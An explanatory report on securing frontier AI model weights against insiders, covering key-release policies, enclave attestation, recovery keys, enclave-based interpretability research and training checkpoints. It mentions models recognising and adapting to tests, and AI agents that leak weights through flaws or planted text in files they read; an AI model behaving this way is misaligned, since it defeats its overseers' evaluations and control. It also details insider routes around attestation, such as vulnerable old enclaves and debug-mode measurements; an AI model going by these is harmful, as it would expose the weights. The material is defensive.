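This is why the intruder in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example needs only a cloud administrator's login. The KMS approves his request because he has just added himself to the policy. He could then restore the policy's original text.

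Someone who monitors only the text of the policy could miss other ways to gain access to a key. On AWS, an administrator can create a grant, which is a separate permission to use the key. Access can also depend on a key's tags and aliases, so a person who can change these labels may be able to use the key. The default administrator permissions also contain wildcards, so when AWS adds an operation whose name matches one, administrators can use it automatically.

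Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a correct release policy gives little protection if too many people have permission to edit it. In the hypothetical laboratory, 8 key administrators can edit the policy. Someone outside that group can appoint a ninth, and could reach the weights by appointing themselves. The laboratory has to trace these permissions back until it reaches a step that nobody can take alone.

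### Five kinds of administrator

| Administrators | What they can do alone | What can limit them | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors of the release policy | Let themselves, or a program of their own, use the key | A quorum for every edit | Officers' time, and a wait for each change |
| Owners of the cloud account | Replace the policy, or take over an editor's account | Several accounts with different owners, each protecting a share of the key | Every loader update needs a change in each account |
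| Maintainers of the list of accepted measurements | Add a program that leaks the weights | The same quorum and delay as for policy edits | Slower updates |
| Operators of the attestation verifier | Approve an enclave that should fail | A second verifier that another team runs | Two services to maintain, and outages when they disagree |
| Holders of backup and recovery keys | Decrypt without any attestation | Splitting the recovery key, or not having one | Slow recovery, or permanent loss of the model |

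These groups may overlap. A small laboratory might give all five jobs to the same few people, which keeps headcount low but leaves nobody able to check anyone else's work.

### Can the account's owner override the policy?

The default key policy on AWS lets the account's administrators grant access to the key through IAM, AWS's general permissions system. *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide from the enclave software company Anjuna, explains that any IAM administrator can therefore write a separate policy that bypasses the attestation requirement for an approved measurement. The requirement stays in the key's own policy, so a reviewer who read only that policy would not see the bypass.

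A customer can remove this power. According to AWS, nobody has any permission on a key unless a policy or grant provides it, including the root user, the owner's login that comes with every account. AWS also publishes policy wording for a compromise, which keeps the root user's access but stops the account from delegating it through IAM. With that wording, only people who can log in as the root user can override the policy directly.

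Excluding the root user as well doesn't fully shut out the owner, because the owner may control who can act in the roles that the policy names. AWS can also restore access to a key that nobody can use anymore. According to a reply in *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys*, a thread on AWS's community forum, the customer creates a user with a prescribed name, AWS phones the account's registered number with a one-time code, and AWS staff confirm that the key is inaccessible before they restore access. An owner who wanted the weights could delete the only role with access and then ask for help, and AWS would have to distinguish this from an honest mistake.

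Containment Chamber is a small project that keeps a master key in an enclave. Its *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal* adds an explicit ban on decryption without attestation. The ban applies even to the root user, who keeps other powers over the key for emergencies. A root user who can edit the policy can still delete the ban and then decrypt, but this takes two steps instead of one, which gives anyone watching the logs a slightly better chance of noticing.

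Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave* also describes a stronger remedy. This remedy splits the master key into shares and protects them with separate keys in several AWS accounts, which different people or teams administer. Each account's administrators review every new measurement independently. An owner who rewrites one policy gets only one share, which is useless alone. This applies threshold decryption's division of power to cloud accounts, and it seems the best available option for a laboratory that has to keep its KMS in AWS.

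Microsoft's cloud documentation, *az keyvault key*, states that people can change a release policy by default, but that no one can alter it once a customer marks it as immutable. The description mentions no exception for the account's owner. Somebody with the right permission could still delete the key, which would stop the service without exposing the weights. Microsoft also keeps the permission to request a key separate from the release policy, so an administrator who gives himself that permission still needs an enclave that satisfies the policy.

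### The list of accepted measurements and the verifier

In AWS's KMS, the accepted measurements are conditions in the policy itself, so a quorum on policy edits would cover them too. Other systems keep a list of accepted measurements outside the policy. The policy might tell the KMS to release the key to any enclave approved by a verifier, a service that checks the signature on an attestation and compares the measurement with the list. This is convenient for a laboratory that updates its loader 26 times a year, because the policy never has to change. But the people who maintain the list then decide which programs get the key, and a quorum on policy edits doesn't cover their changes.

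The verifier's operators can, without changing the list, alter the service so that it approves everything, including an unprotected program on an ordinary server. A deliberate change of a line or two could look like one of the honest validation mistakes that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about. The logs might not help much, because they would accurately record that the verifier approved the enclave.

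NVIDIA assigns the accepted measurements, the verifier's policy, the release policy and the KMS configuration to a single key-release authority, which by default doesn't administer the servers. This division makes sense between companies that distrust one another, but inside a laboratory it could give one team, and perhaps one person, four ways to reach the weights.

Suppose the invented laboratory requires a quorum for policy edits but places no other limit on these jobs. Three engineers, whom it had moved to permitted interfaces, maintain the list. Four server administrators run the verifier, and two legal staff each hold a complete backup key. If all nine can get the encrypted file, each of them can copy the weights without changing the policy. The quorum had reduced the count from 65 to 57, but these nine people raise it to 66.

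The laboratory can reduce the risk from the three list maintainers by requiring the policy quorum to approve changes to the list. It can also have a second team write and run another verifier, and set the KMS to release the key only if both verifiers approve. If each team has four operators, *p* is 0.001 and compromises are independent, the chance that both teams include a compromised person in a given year is about 1 in 63,000, compared with about 1 in 250 for a single team. However, both verifiers must handle every new firmware version and certificate correctly, and a bug in either could stop servers from restarting.

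### Delays and logs

RAND's fourth security level requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that gives access to the weights, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices can't propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The same delay would suit release policies, because an attacker who had hijacked three officers' accounts could otherwise meet a three-of-five quorum in minutes. But a change proposed on Friday evening could still be approved on Saturday evening, when few people are looking, so the laboratory would do better to require a full working day. The delay would matter little for a loader that changes every two weeks.

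A delay works only if others can see the proposal and block it. The KMS should therefore notify all officers, and preferably some people outside the key team, as soon as anyone proposes a change.

Administrators must not be able to alter the logs, or a thief with their access could edit the policy, take the key and delete the record. RAND's second level calls for logs that people can add to but can't edit. The fourth level protects them with hardware, for example by sending entries to a separate network over a one-way link. Building and staffing such a network is expensive, but alerting on every policy edit, grant and change of label takes little work because these events are rare.

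Logging protects less well against key theft than against bulk copying, because someone who already has the encrypted weights needs only the 32-byte key and will have it before anybody reads the alert. This is another reason for the laboratory to keep key administrators away from the encrypted file.

### Policies that nobody can change

An immutable release policy gives the strongest protection against a dishonest editor, because nobody can add a malicious loader to it. It is also the hardest to work with, because nobody can add a new legitimate loader or remove one that turns out to have a flaw.

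People have also regretted making other settings immutable. On Microsoft's support forum, marcj (2026) reported locking a backup vault's settings and then needing to change how long it kept data. marcj was told that neither the account's owners nor Microsoft's support staff could remove the lock. That lock protects backups rather than keys, but a laboratory that locked its release policy too early would face a similar problem.

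The laboratory could instead create a new key for each version of the loader, with an immutable policy that accepts only that version. When the laboratory updates the loader, the old version encrypts the data key under the new key and passes it to the new version. The old version must first check that the new one is legitimate, for example by verifying a certificate signed by the officers. As with a KMS inside the enclave, the power to decrypt moves to whoever approves the new version, so this is an improvement only if signing the certificate requires a quorum and editing the release policy did not.

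### Withdrawing old enclaves

Fixing a flaw in the loader doesn't protect the weights while the KMS still accepts the old version. A server administrator can keep a copy of the old loader and start it in a genuine enclave. The hardware reports the loader's measurement correctly, and the KMS releases the key because that measurement is still on its list. The administrator then uses the flaw to run his own code inside the enclave and read out the key or the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and describe such attacks as potentially devastating. They recommend removing a loader's access to the key whenever the laboratory retires it, even if nobody has found a flaw.

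In the invented laboratory, all 60 host and cluster administrators can start an old loader, so forgetting to withdraw a single measurement could undo most of what the enclaves achieved, at least for administrators with the skill to exploit the flaw. The officers also have to identify every affected version. If the flaw was in the first loader and the engineers fixed it in the twentieth, the officers must withdraw 19 measurements. They must also make sure nobody brings them back by restoring an old copy of the policy from a backup.

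Engineers have good reason to keep at least one old version in case an update fails. Keeping only the previous version, and only for a few days after each update, meets most of that need. After a security fix, though, the laboratory has to give up the ability to go back, even if the new version crashes more often.

### Urgent firmware fixes

A flaw in a chip's firmware causes the same problem in every enclave on that chip. A thief can leave one server on the old firmware, start the current loader on it and attack the enclave through the flaw. To prevent this, the officers must raise the minimum firmware version in the release policy as well as update the servers.

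RAND's third security level requires a company to install critical security updates on production systems within seven days, down from 21 days at the second level. Both limits include firmware. Seven days is enough time to approve an update carefully, but the company may not want to wait that long if attackers are already using the flaw that the update fixes.

Suppose the laboratory can update 20 of its 200 servers every four hours, so updating all of them takes 40 hours. If the officers wait until every server is updated before they raise the minimum version, the weights stay exposed for those 40 hours. If they raise it at once, running servers keep the key, but those without the update can't restart. Each server restarts about every 12 hours, so after 12 hours only the 60 updated servers would be working. For most models, exposure for a day or two may be the lesser harm, but if the laboratory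 considers a model dangerous, losing most of its server capacity for a day seems the better choice.

Raising the minimum version quickly is fairly safe, because it only removes access. Sometimes the fix also requires changes to the loader, so the officers have to add a measurement within hours. Much of the new code may come from the chip's manufacturer. An insider could add a leak to that update and expect less scrutiny than usual, because everybody wants the service back. The laboratory can reduce the risk by limiting emergency updates to the fix itself and keeping its normal review for new measurements, even if servers stay down longer. RAND's fifth level likewise doesn't allow staff to break a security policy to restore a service.

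### Recovery keys

A recovery key is a spare that lets the laboratory decrypt its model if the KMS fails. It works without attestation, so its holder can bypass the enclave's protections. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, certain people in operations, legal or law-enforcement roles may have emergency access to all the relevant keys. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many defences at once and because some of the departments that hold it know little about technology and are easier to attack.

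The form of the backup affects what a thief can do with it. Microsoft lets a customer download a backup of a key, but encrypts the file so that it can be restored only to Microsoft's key vaults or HSMs in the same geographical area. Someone who steals the file from a safe can't read the key, and would need a vault to restore it to. A printed copy of the same key would let anyone who photographed it decrypt the weights.

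RAND's fifth level forbids backup keys and every other alternative way to get access. RAND says that no company can currently achieve the whole level, but a laboratory could adopt this rule without the rest of the level.

The argument for the rule is that nobody can steal, sell or surrender a key that doesn't exist. The rule also removes a permission that is easy to forget, because a recovery key may go unused for years while its holders change jobs. And theft is harder to undo than loss, because a laboratory can train a replacement for a lost model but can't recall a stolen copy.

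The main argument against the rule is that a mistaken deletion, a faulty update or an angry employee could destroy the model. By default, AWS's key administrators can schedule a key for deletion, though the customer can withhold that permission. An unrecoverable key thus reduces the risk that an insider steals the model but increases the damage an insider could do by sabotage. The laboratory might also be unable to give a court or regulator access to the weights. Staff who fear losing the model may keep an unofficial plaintext copy, which would be worse than a recovery key in a safe.

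Which risk is greater depends largely on how the laboratory would protect a recovery key. Suppose that having none adds a 1% yearly chance of losing the model, and compare three ways of keeping one:

| Recovery key (invented numbers) | Added yearly chance of theft | Having no recovery key is better if a theft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Two people each hold a complete copy, with *p* = 0.01 | About 2% | More than half as much harm as a loss |
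| Any three of five officers can rebuild it, with *p* = 0.01 and independent compromises | About 0.001% | More than 1,000 times as much harm |
| The same, plus a 0.5% chance that an attacker controls something all five rely on | About 0.5% | More than twice as much harm |

The first row shows why letting individuals hold complete copies of a key is a bad idea for almost any model. The other two rows differ only in whether the officers can fail together, so the case for unrecoverable keys depends mostly on how much the laboratory trusts its quorum. If a model could help someone cause mass casualties, its theft could easily do more than twice as much harm as its loss, and in that case RAND's rule is reasonable.

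The laboratory can also make losing the data key less likely without giving anyone a recovery key. Enclaves in three data centres could each hold the data key and pass it to a replacement enclave after checking its attestation. If each site had an independent 1% chance of losing the key in a year, the chance of losing all three copies would be one in a million, even without replacements. A faulty update sent to all three sites at once could still destroy every copy, so the laboratory should update one site at a time and check that each has restarted successfully before updating the next.

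## Research and debugging that still need plaintext weights

Thirty researchers at the invented laboratory still work on readable copies of the model. Those copies are outside the enclave, so neither attestation nor tighter control of keys, builds and release policies protects them. With *p* at 0.001, the chance that at least one of the 30 is compromised in a year is 3.0%, nearly half of the 6.3% for all 65 people who can copy the weights. To lower that chance, the laboratory has to find out what these researchers do with the weights and offer them another way to do it.

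### What each kind of work needs

Several things could replace a plaintext copy of the weights. A permitted interface offers fixed operations, such as sending a prompt and getting an answer. An enclave job runs a researcher's own program on the real weights inside an enclave and returns a limited result. A smaller model can stand in for the frontier model and is less of a loss if stolen. Random weights are random numbers in a file with the same layout as the real model, so they are worthless to a thief.

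Some of this work concerns activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates in each layer as it processes a prompt. Researchers read them to see what the model represents internally, and alter them to see how its behaviour changes.

| Work | What can replace plaintext | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Running prompts | A permitted interface | Very little |
| Reading activations | An enclave job; a smaller model for developing the method | Speed, and the freedom to browse raw data |
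| Changing activations | An enclave job; a smaller model for developing the method | Quick trial and error, if somebody must approve each job |
| Fine-tuning | A permitted interface or an enclave job | A close view of training when it goes wrong |
| Tracing numerical errors | Random weights or a smaller model for some errors, an enclave job that reports statistics for others | The ability to stop the program and look |
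| Tuning accelerator code | Random weights | Realistic workloads, for some models |
| Converting formats | An enclave job | The ability to inspect a faulty file |
| Studying the weights themselves | An enclave job for a known calculation; a smaller model for trying out ideas | The chance of noticing something nobody thought to calculate |

Tuning accelerator code is the easiest case after running prompts. To make the model run faster, an engineer needs the right multiplications in the right order, but the values hardly matter, so random weights can usually stand in for the real ones. Mixture-of-experts models complicate this because they send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. With random weights, tokens would go to different sub-networks than with trained ones, so some accelerators would look busier or idler than they really are. The laboratory could record how often the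 real model uses each sub-network and make the random version follow the same pattern.

Converting the model to another file format is also fairly easy. An engineer can test the converter on random weights, then run it in an enclave that reads one encrypted file and writes another. She can then send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers.

Numerical errors are harder to debug without the real weights. Computers store each number with limited precision, so small errors build up over a long calculation, and sometimes a value grows too large for its format and corrupts the results that depend on it. Random weights will reproduce some of these faults. But trained models often contain a few unusually large values that random weights lack, and some faults appear only when the full-size model processes a particular prompt.

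RAND claims that most uses of the weights don't require flexible read access to all of them. This seems right for the kinds of work in the table, since only open-ended study of the weights and debugging of numerical errors sometimes need a plaintext copy. But RAND gives no count of people or hours, and its claim is about what the work requires, not what current tools do. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) gives users the full weights. If a laboratory withdrew read permission before replacing those tools, it would stop the research.

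Suppose that 10 of the hypothetical laboratory's 30 researchers study activations, 4 convert formats, 10 trace numerical errors and 6 study the weights themselves. With suitable tools, the first 14 could give up plaintext access entirely. The other 16 would still need it occasionally, and the chance of a compromise among them would be 1.6% a year.

### RAND's permitted interfaces

At RAND's third security level, even authorised staff may work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard. This rule applies to every copy of the weights and prohibits direct read access, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND describes three kinds of interface that would satisfy the rule, but lets the security team reject any it considers too weak.

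The most restrictive kind offers only operations that the security team has certified as difficult to abuse. For ordinary use, it accepts text and returns tokens, or the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two operations for trusted researchers. One takes a prompt in numerical form and returns the results of the model's final layer. The other takes gradients for the final layer, which describe how its results should change, and returns the matching gradients for the input. Neither operation returns any weights. They also return nothing from the middle layers, so they would be of little use to the 10 researchers who study activations.

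A more flexible environment lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits the total output, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. This suits researchers who don't know in advance which operations they will need.

The most flexible option is an isolated room. Its computers have no network connection and no working USB or Bluetooth, and guards stop storage devices from entering or leaving. Engineers inside can read everything. RAND considers this promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to scale. It works only if people can't carry much out on paper or in their heads, and if the guards can find very small devices. A memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes, the size of the hypothetical laboratory's model.

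RAND also wants any code that handles the weights to be small and to use as little outside code as possible. Research software falls short of this standard. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the software used to train models has enormous, sprawling dependencies, and that some of its documentation warns against using it in a secure environment.

When an enclave runs researchers' own code, the loader should decrypt the weights and erase the data key from memory before that code starts. The key is only 32 bytes, so a cap on output won't stop it from leaking.

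### Reading a model's internals remotely

NNsight is an open-source Python library for writing experiments that read or change a model's activations. A researcher can write an experiment on a laptop and use NNsight to send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service. NDIF runs the experiment on a large model on its own machines and returns only the values the researcher chose to save. NDIF exists mainly to share expensive hardware, and the weights of the models it hosts are public, so it doesn't need to stop users from extracting them. A developer could organise research on a secret model in the same way if it added an enclave and restricted what users could save.

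*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test of this kind of research in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used the enclave to run vllm-lens, an interpretability library from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. On eight H200 GPUs, the enclave made the work 33.4% slower, compared with 6.7% for ordinary serving of the same model.

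The difference comes from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. Serving software normally records the sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens copies out activations using small pieces of Python that run alongside each layer. A replay would skip that code, so the library turns replay off. Every instruction then travels separately over the link between the processor and GPU, which the enclave encrypts.

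A more detailed set of timings, which seem to come from another model, separates the causes:

| Set-up | Without the enclave | With the enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving, replay on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Ordinary serving, replay off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vllm-lens, replay off | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off replay makes the model about three and a half times slower even without an enclave, so researchers who use vllm-lens already accept a much larger slowdown than the enclave adds. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers under study, but nobody had yet added this option to vllm-lens.

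These are a vendor's figures, but they make it plausible that the invented laboratory's 10 activation researchers could work in an enclave. But the enclave would need to contain the large serving program that vllm-lens is built on, and 115 of the laboratory's employees help write its serving software. Any of them could plant code that tries to send out weights. The main protection against these employees and the researchers would be erasing the key and limiting the output.

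Much of the demand for better tools comes from outside evaluators, who want to examine models that developers won't hand over. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that prompt-only tests are becoming less reliable for behaviour such as deception, because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also argues that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks.

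*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that evaluators might get into black-box, grey-box and white-box. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, compares types of evaluator access with the security risks they create. A developer could grade its own staff's access in the same way. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that access to weights may need to be limited to only some people within the developer's organisation.

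### Why internals can reveal weights

A layer multiplies its input by its weights to produce its output. Someone who sees both the input and the output can solve for the weights, just as 6 = 2*w* gives *w* = 3. A real layer has far more unknowns, so this takes many more input-output pairs, but researchers who study activations collect such pairs in bulk.

RAND warns that code that returns one weight at a time can return all of them if run often enough. An engineer who can choose any formula for scoring the model and see the score can also extract the weights. Because people can extract a model through an interface that has no download function, every interface to a model's internals needs a limit on its output.

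Such a limit would require researchers to analyze large sets of activations inside the enclave and take out only the results. If the laboratory's model has 100 layers and each passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, one token produces 3.2 megabytes of activations. A test of 5,000 questions, at 200 tokens each, produces 3.2 terabytes, which is more than the model itself. If the result were a probe, a simple detector for one concept in one layer, the researcher would take out about 32 kilobytes.

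*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving evaluators a standard interface inside an enclave that provides analytical signals but no raw parameters. Results leave through a controlled route, which limits how much of the model anyone can extract.

### The trial by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in which the non-profit OpenMined tested whether two organisations could evaluate a model in an enclave without showing each other their secrets. Anthropic supplied the model, and UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, supplied the questions.

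The test used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's confidential questions. The enclave used an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

A researcher first wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and the data, with the same structure as the originals but invented contents. Staff at both organisations read, approved and signed the program. The enclave then received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

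The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

The trial was very small. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, while the invented laboratory's model has a trillion. Beers and Toner write that the largest models will need significant engineering work but that the basic research problems are solved. Trask and colleagues are more cautious and say researchers still need to study whether timing differences between the GPUs in a large cluster could leak information about a model.

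The researcher in the trial could also see the model's architecture. That would matter to Anthropic if the researcher worked for someone else, but it would matter much less inside a laboratory, where many employees already know the architecture. Trask and colleagues suggest that NNsight might help hide it.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind test of one of its models. Two outside evaluators, the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used unpublished prompts. They couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses to them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the test the first of its kind for a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as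 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

This is much better evidence that enclaves can protect a commercial model during an evaluation than the GPT-2 trial was. But both exercises only involved running prompts, which is the first and easiest task in the table. The vllm-lens test is the closest evidence for work on a model's internals.

### Debuggers, counters and production keys

Besides debuggers, enclaves disable traces, which record what a program did, and performance counters, which count events such as fetches from memory. These tools help find the cause of a crash or delay, but someone could also use them to infer the data being processed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps and performance counters on the accelerator could bypass the enclave's protection.

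NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode in which programs run much as they do in the protected mode, but the performance counters work and the security protections are off. An engineer can use it to find out why a program is slow in an enclave, as long as the GPU holds random weights rather than the real ones.

The KMS must never release a production key to an enclave in debug mode, even for an hour or for a trusted engineer. Anyone with the debugger could read the weights or the key, even if the enclave were running exactly the loader that the officers approved. On AWS, an enclave in debug mode reports an all-zero measurement, so a normal release policy refuses it. But if an engineer adds that measurement to the policy to get a test working, any program could get the key by starting in debug mode.

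A separate KMS for testing, which holds only the keys to random weights, removes most of the temptation. For a fault that appears only with the real weights, the engineer can write a diagnostic version of the loader that reports, for example, the largest value in each layer and the first layer to produce an invalid number. Two colleagues review it, and the officers approve it for a single run. The engineer gets a few hundred numbers instead of the weights, but each new guess about the fault needs another version and another review, so a search that takes an afternoon with a debugger might take a week.

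### A workable exception

The diagnostic loader will not be enough for some problems, and refusing all plaintext access would encourage researchers to keep unofficial copies. RAND's third level includes most of what a reasonable exception needs: no persistent access, periodic renewal of permissions, and a security review before sensitive actions.

The invented laboratory could name eight people for this work instead of giving access to all 16 researchers who occasionally need plaintext. The chance that at least one of the eight is compromised in a year is 0.8%, half the figure for the 16. A researcher with a problem would explain it to one of the eight, who may know less about her code. A session could work like this:

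1. The researcher writes down the problem and shows that random weights, a smaller model and an enclave job couldn't solve it.
2. A security officer and an approver from another team authorise two of the eight, by name, for one working day.
3. The two work together in an isolated room, on a computer that keeps the plaintext weights only in memory and records the screen.
4. They leave with written notes, which a guard checks, and the computer loses the weights when it shuts down.
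5. Within a week, somebody from another team compares the recording with the stated purpose.

Two people are always present, so a thief needs an accomplice or a few minutes alone. If compromises are independent, the chance that at least two of the eight people are compromised in a year is about 1 in 36,000. The real risk is higher because a colleague can look away and a guard can miss a memory card. The laboratory should therefore still count all eight as people who might be able to copy the weights.

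Reviewers should also identify which tool would have made the session unnecessary. If the laboratory opens the room three times in a year for the same kind of fault, it should build a check for that fault into the diagnostic loader.

### What the restrictions cost researchers

RAND's evidence on productivity is expert opinion, and the experts disagreed. They argued heatedly about the strictest measures and about limits on output. Some thought a laboratory could impose output limits without seriously restricting legitimate work, while others expected severe harm to productivity.

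The enclave tests measured delay, which is only one of the drawbacks. The 33.4% slowdown with GLM-5.1 means a team would need about a third more GPU time for the same experiments, which a laboratory can buy. Waiting for approval is probably a bigger problem. In the 2024 trial, the steps done by people took almost 27 of the 28 minutes. If a researcher tries ten variations of an experiment a day and each needs a similar call, she spends almost four and a half hours a day on approvals.

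The hypothetical laboratory could avoid most of this by approving the research tool once, with its output limit, and letting the researcher run as many variations as she likes within that limit. She would still have to decide in advance what to measure. Neither test measures how often researchers would drop an idea because it took too long to try. The laboratory could find out by moving half of its activation researchers to the enclave for three months and comparing how many experiments each half finishes.

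### AI agents on researchers' accounts

Researchers also give some of this work to AI agents, which write and run experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked at Anthropic with no human operator, according to the company's first risk report of 2026. An agent that uses a researcher's login can do anything the login allows, including reading plaintext weights or approving a colleague's request.

RAND's first and most basic security level requires each account to have a single user. An agent that uses a researcher's account breaks this rule, and nobody can then tell from the logs whether the researcher or the agent opened a file. The laboratory should give every agent its own account, with no plaintext access and no power to approve anything. RAND's third level bars third-party services from the weights, so a coding agent that runs on another company's model shouldn't be able to read them.

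Agents that run on the same model are better counted together as one additional insider than as separate people, because whatever leads one to leak the weights could affect them all. The cause might be a flaw in the model, a change to its standing instructions, or text that an outsider has planted in a file the agents read. Suppose each of the 30 researchers runs ten agents that have the same access as the researcher. If the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, the risk for the group rises from 3.0% to 3.9%. The earlier formula would overstate the risk at 28%, because it would treat the researchers and agents as 330 independent people.

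Moving agents to a permitted interface removes most of that increase, but the agents can still send requests all night. If each agent has its own output allowance, a researcher with ten agents can take out eleven times as much as a researcher with none. A researcher and her agents should therefore share one allowance. RAND suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts that have an allowance, for example 50. If agents' accounts counted separately, five researchers with nine agents each would use up all 50.

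## Training checkpoints and fine-tuned copies

The invented laboratory's controls so far protect only one file, the finished two-terabyte model. Training leaves dozens of earlier versions in storage, some almost as capable, and staff make more copies to test, adapt and back up the model. A thief who can't get the key to the served model can instead steal a checkpoint from the last week of training if it is readable on the training cluster. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can likewise defeat a served model's confidentiality.

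### From the first checkpoint to release

Suppose the laboratory spent 100 days training its model on several thousand accelerators and saved a checkpoint every two hours, 1,200 in all. Engineers deleted most of them but kept the ten latest, plus one from every fifth day in case a fault went unnoticed for a while.

The laboratory then post-trained the model to follow instructions, work through harder problems and decline dangerous requests. Teams tried different data and settings and saved 40 intermediate versions. Evaluators took six copies for testing, product teams made ten fine-tuned versions, and storage administrators sent backups of five checkpoints to an outside storage company.

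| Copies in storage (invented numbers) | Number | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | 30 | 14 TB | 420 TB |
| Intermediate post-training versions | 40 | 2 TB | 80 TB |
| Evaluation copies | 6 | 2 TB | 12 TB |
| Fine-tuned versions | 10 | 2 TB | 20 TB |
| Backups of checkpoints | 5 | 14 TB | 70 TB |
| Released model | 1 | 2 TB | 2 TB |
| Total | 92 | | 604 TB |

The released model is one file in 92 and about 0.3% of the data. Compressed and distilled versions would make the list longer still.

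A checkpoint is seven times the size of the released model because training needs more than the weights. An algorithm called the optimiser makes small changes to the weights, many thousands of times over, and these changes are often too small for a 16-bit number to record. In one common 16-bit format the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Training software therefore also keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of each weight. The optimiser adds two more 32-bit numbers per weight. One is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, which show how changing it would affect the model's errors, and the other is a running average of their squares. In bytes per parameter, that makes:

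2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (master weight) + 4 + 4 (the two averages) = 14

The checkpoint for a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes. Some software reduces this to 12 terabytes by leaving out the 16-bit weights, which it can recover by rounding the master copy.

A thief doesn't need the whole checkpoint. He can leave out the optimizer's running averages, round the master weights to 16 bits and copy two terabytes, the same amount as for the released model. He needs the averages only to resume training exactly where the laboratory stopped.

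A checkpoint from the fifth day of pretraining is probably not worth stealing, but one from the last day contains most of what the model learned from its training data. Post-training can also add much more ability, especially in reasoning and programming, so a thief who only wants the most capable model would choose a late version. A thief who wants help with something dangerous might prefer a version from before the laboratory taught the model to refuse such requests.

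### Who can reach the other copies

The laboratory has to count everyone who can read at least one usable version of the model. More copies don't add risk if only the same people can read them. If all 92 files were under the same controls as the released model, the count would stay at the earlier figure of 65.

If only the served model is in enclaves, and the laboratory trains, tests and stores everything else on ordinary machines, the 60 host and cluster administrators can again read the weights from memory on the training machines. The 20 storage administrators can read the checkpoints, and 15 people at the storage company can read the backups. Of the researchers and engineers whom the laboratory moved to permitted interfaces, 40 have access because they run the training, and 25 because they test intermediate versions on a server of their own. These 160 people bring the count to 225. With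 *p* at 0.001, the chance that at least one of the 225 is compromised in a year is 20.2%, compared with 6.3% for the 65.

### Hardened training or training inside enclaves

Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch two ways to protect a model before it is ready to serve. In "best-effort secure training and immediate destruction", the developer trains on ordinary but well-defended machines, encrypts the finished model and immediately destroys the plaintext. In confidential training and provisioning, the developer trains the model, finishes it and encrypts it for serving without the weights ever leaving an enclave in plaintext.

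The first option needs no special hardware and lets engineers keep their usual tools, but employees can still copy the weights until the plaintext is destroyed. If training and post-training together take six months, 225 people can copy the weights for half the year and 65 for the other half, which gives a yearly risk of 13.5%. Hardening the machines should lower that figure, though it is hard to estimate by how much. A laboratory that starts training its next model as soon as it finishes this one always has plaintext on the cluster, so its yearly risk goes back to 20.2%.

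Destroying checkpoints is also easy to get wrong, because somebody has to find every copy first. The laboratory can make this easier by having each training machine encrypt its part of a checkpoint before writing it to storage. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one processor core could encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-GCM. At that rate, encrypting a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 17 minutes on one core and about a second on 1,000 cores. Encryption would remove plaintext access for the 20 storage administrators and the storage company's 15 staff while adding very little time, so it seems worth doing whichever option the laboratory chooses.

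With the second option, the 60 host and cluster administrators also lose access, and the 25 evaluators can use a permitted interface. The 40 training engineers are harder to exclude because their code runs inside the enclave and handles the plaintext weights, which puts them in the same position as the 15 people who wrote the loader.

| Approach (invented numbers) | People who can copy the weights | Yearly *P*, with *p* = 0.001 |
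|---|---|---|
| Enclaves for the served model only | 225 | 20.2% |
| Hardened training, with plaintext destroyed after six months | 225, then 65 | 13.5% |
| Enclaves from the start of training | 105 | 10.0% |

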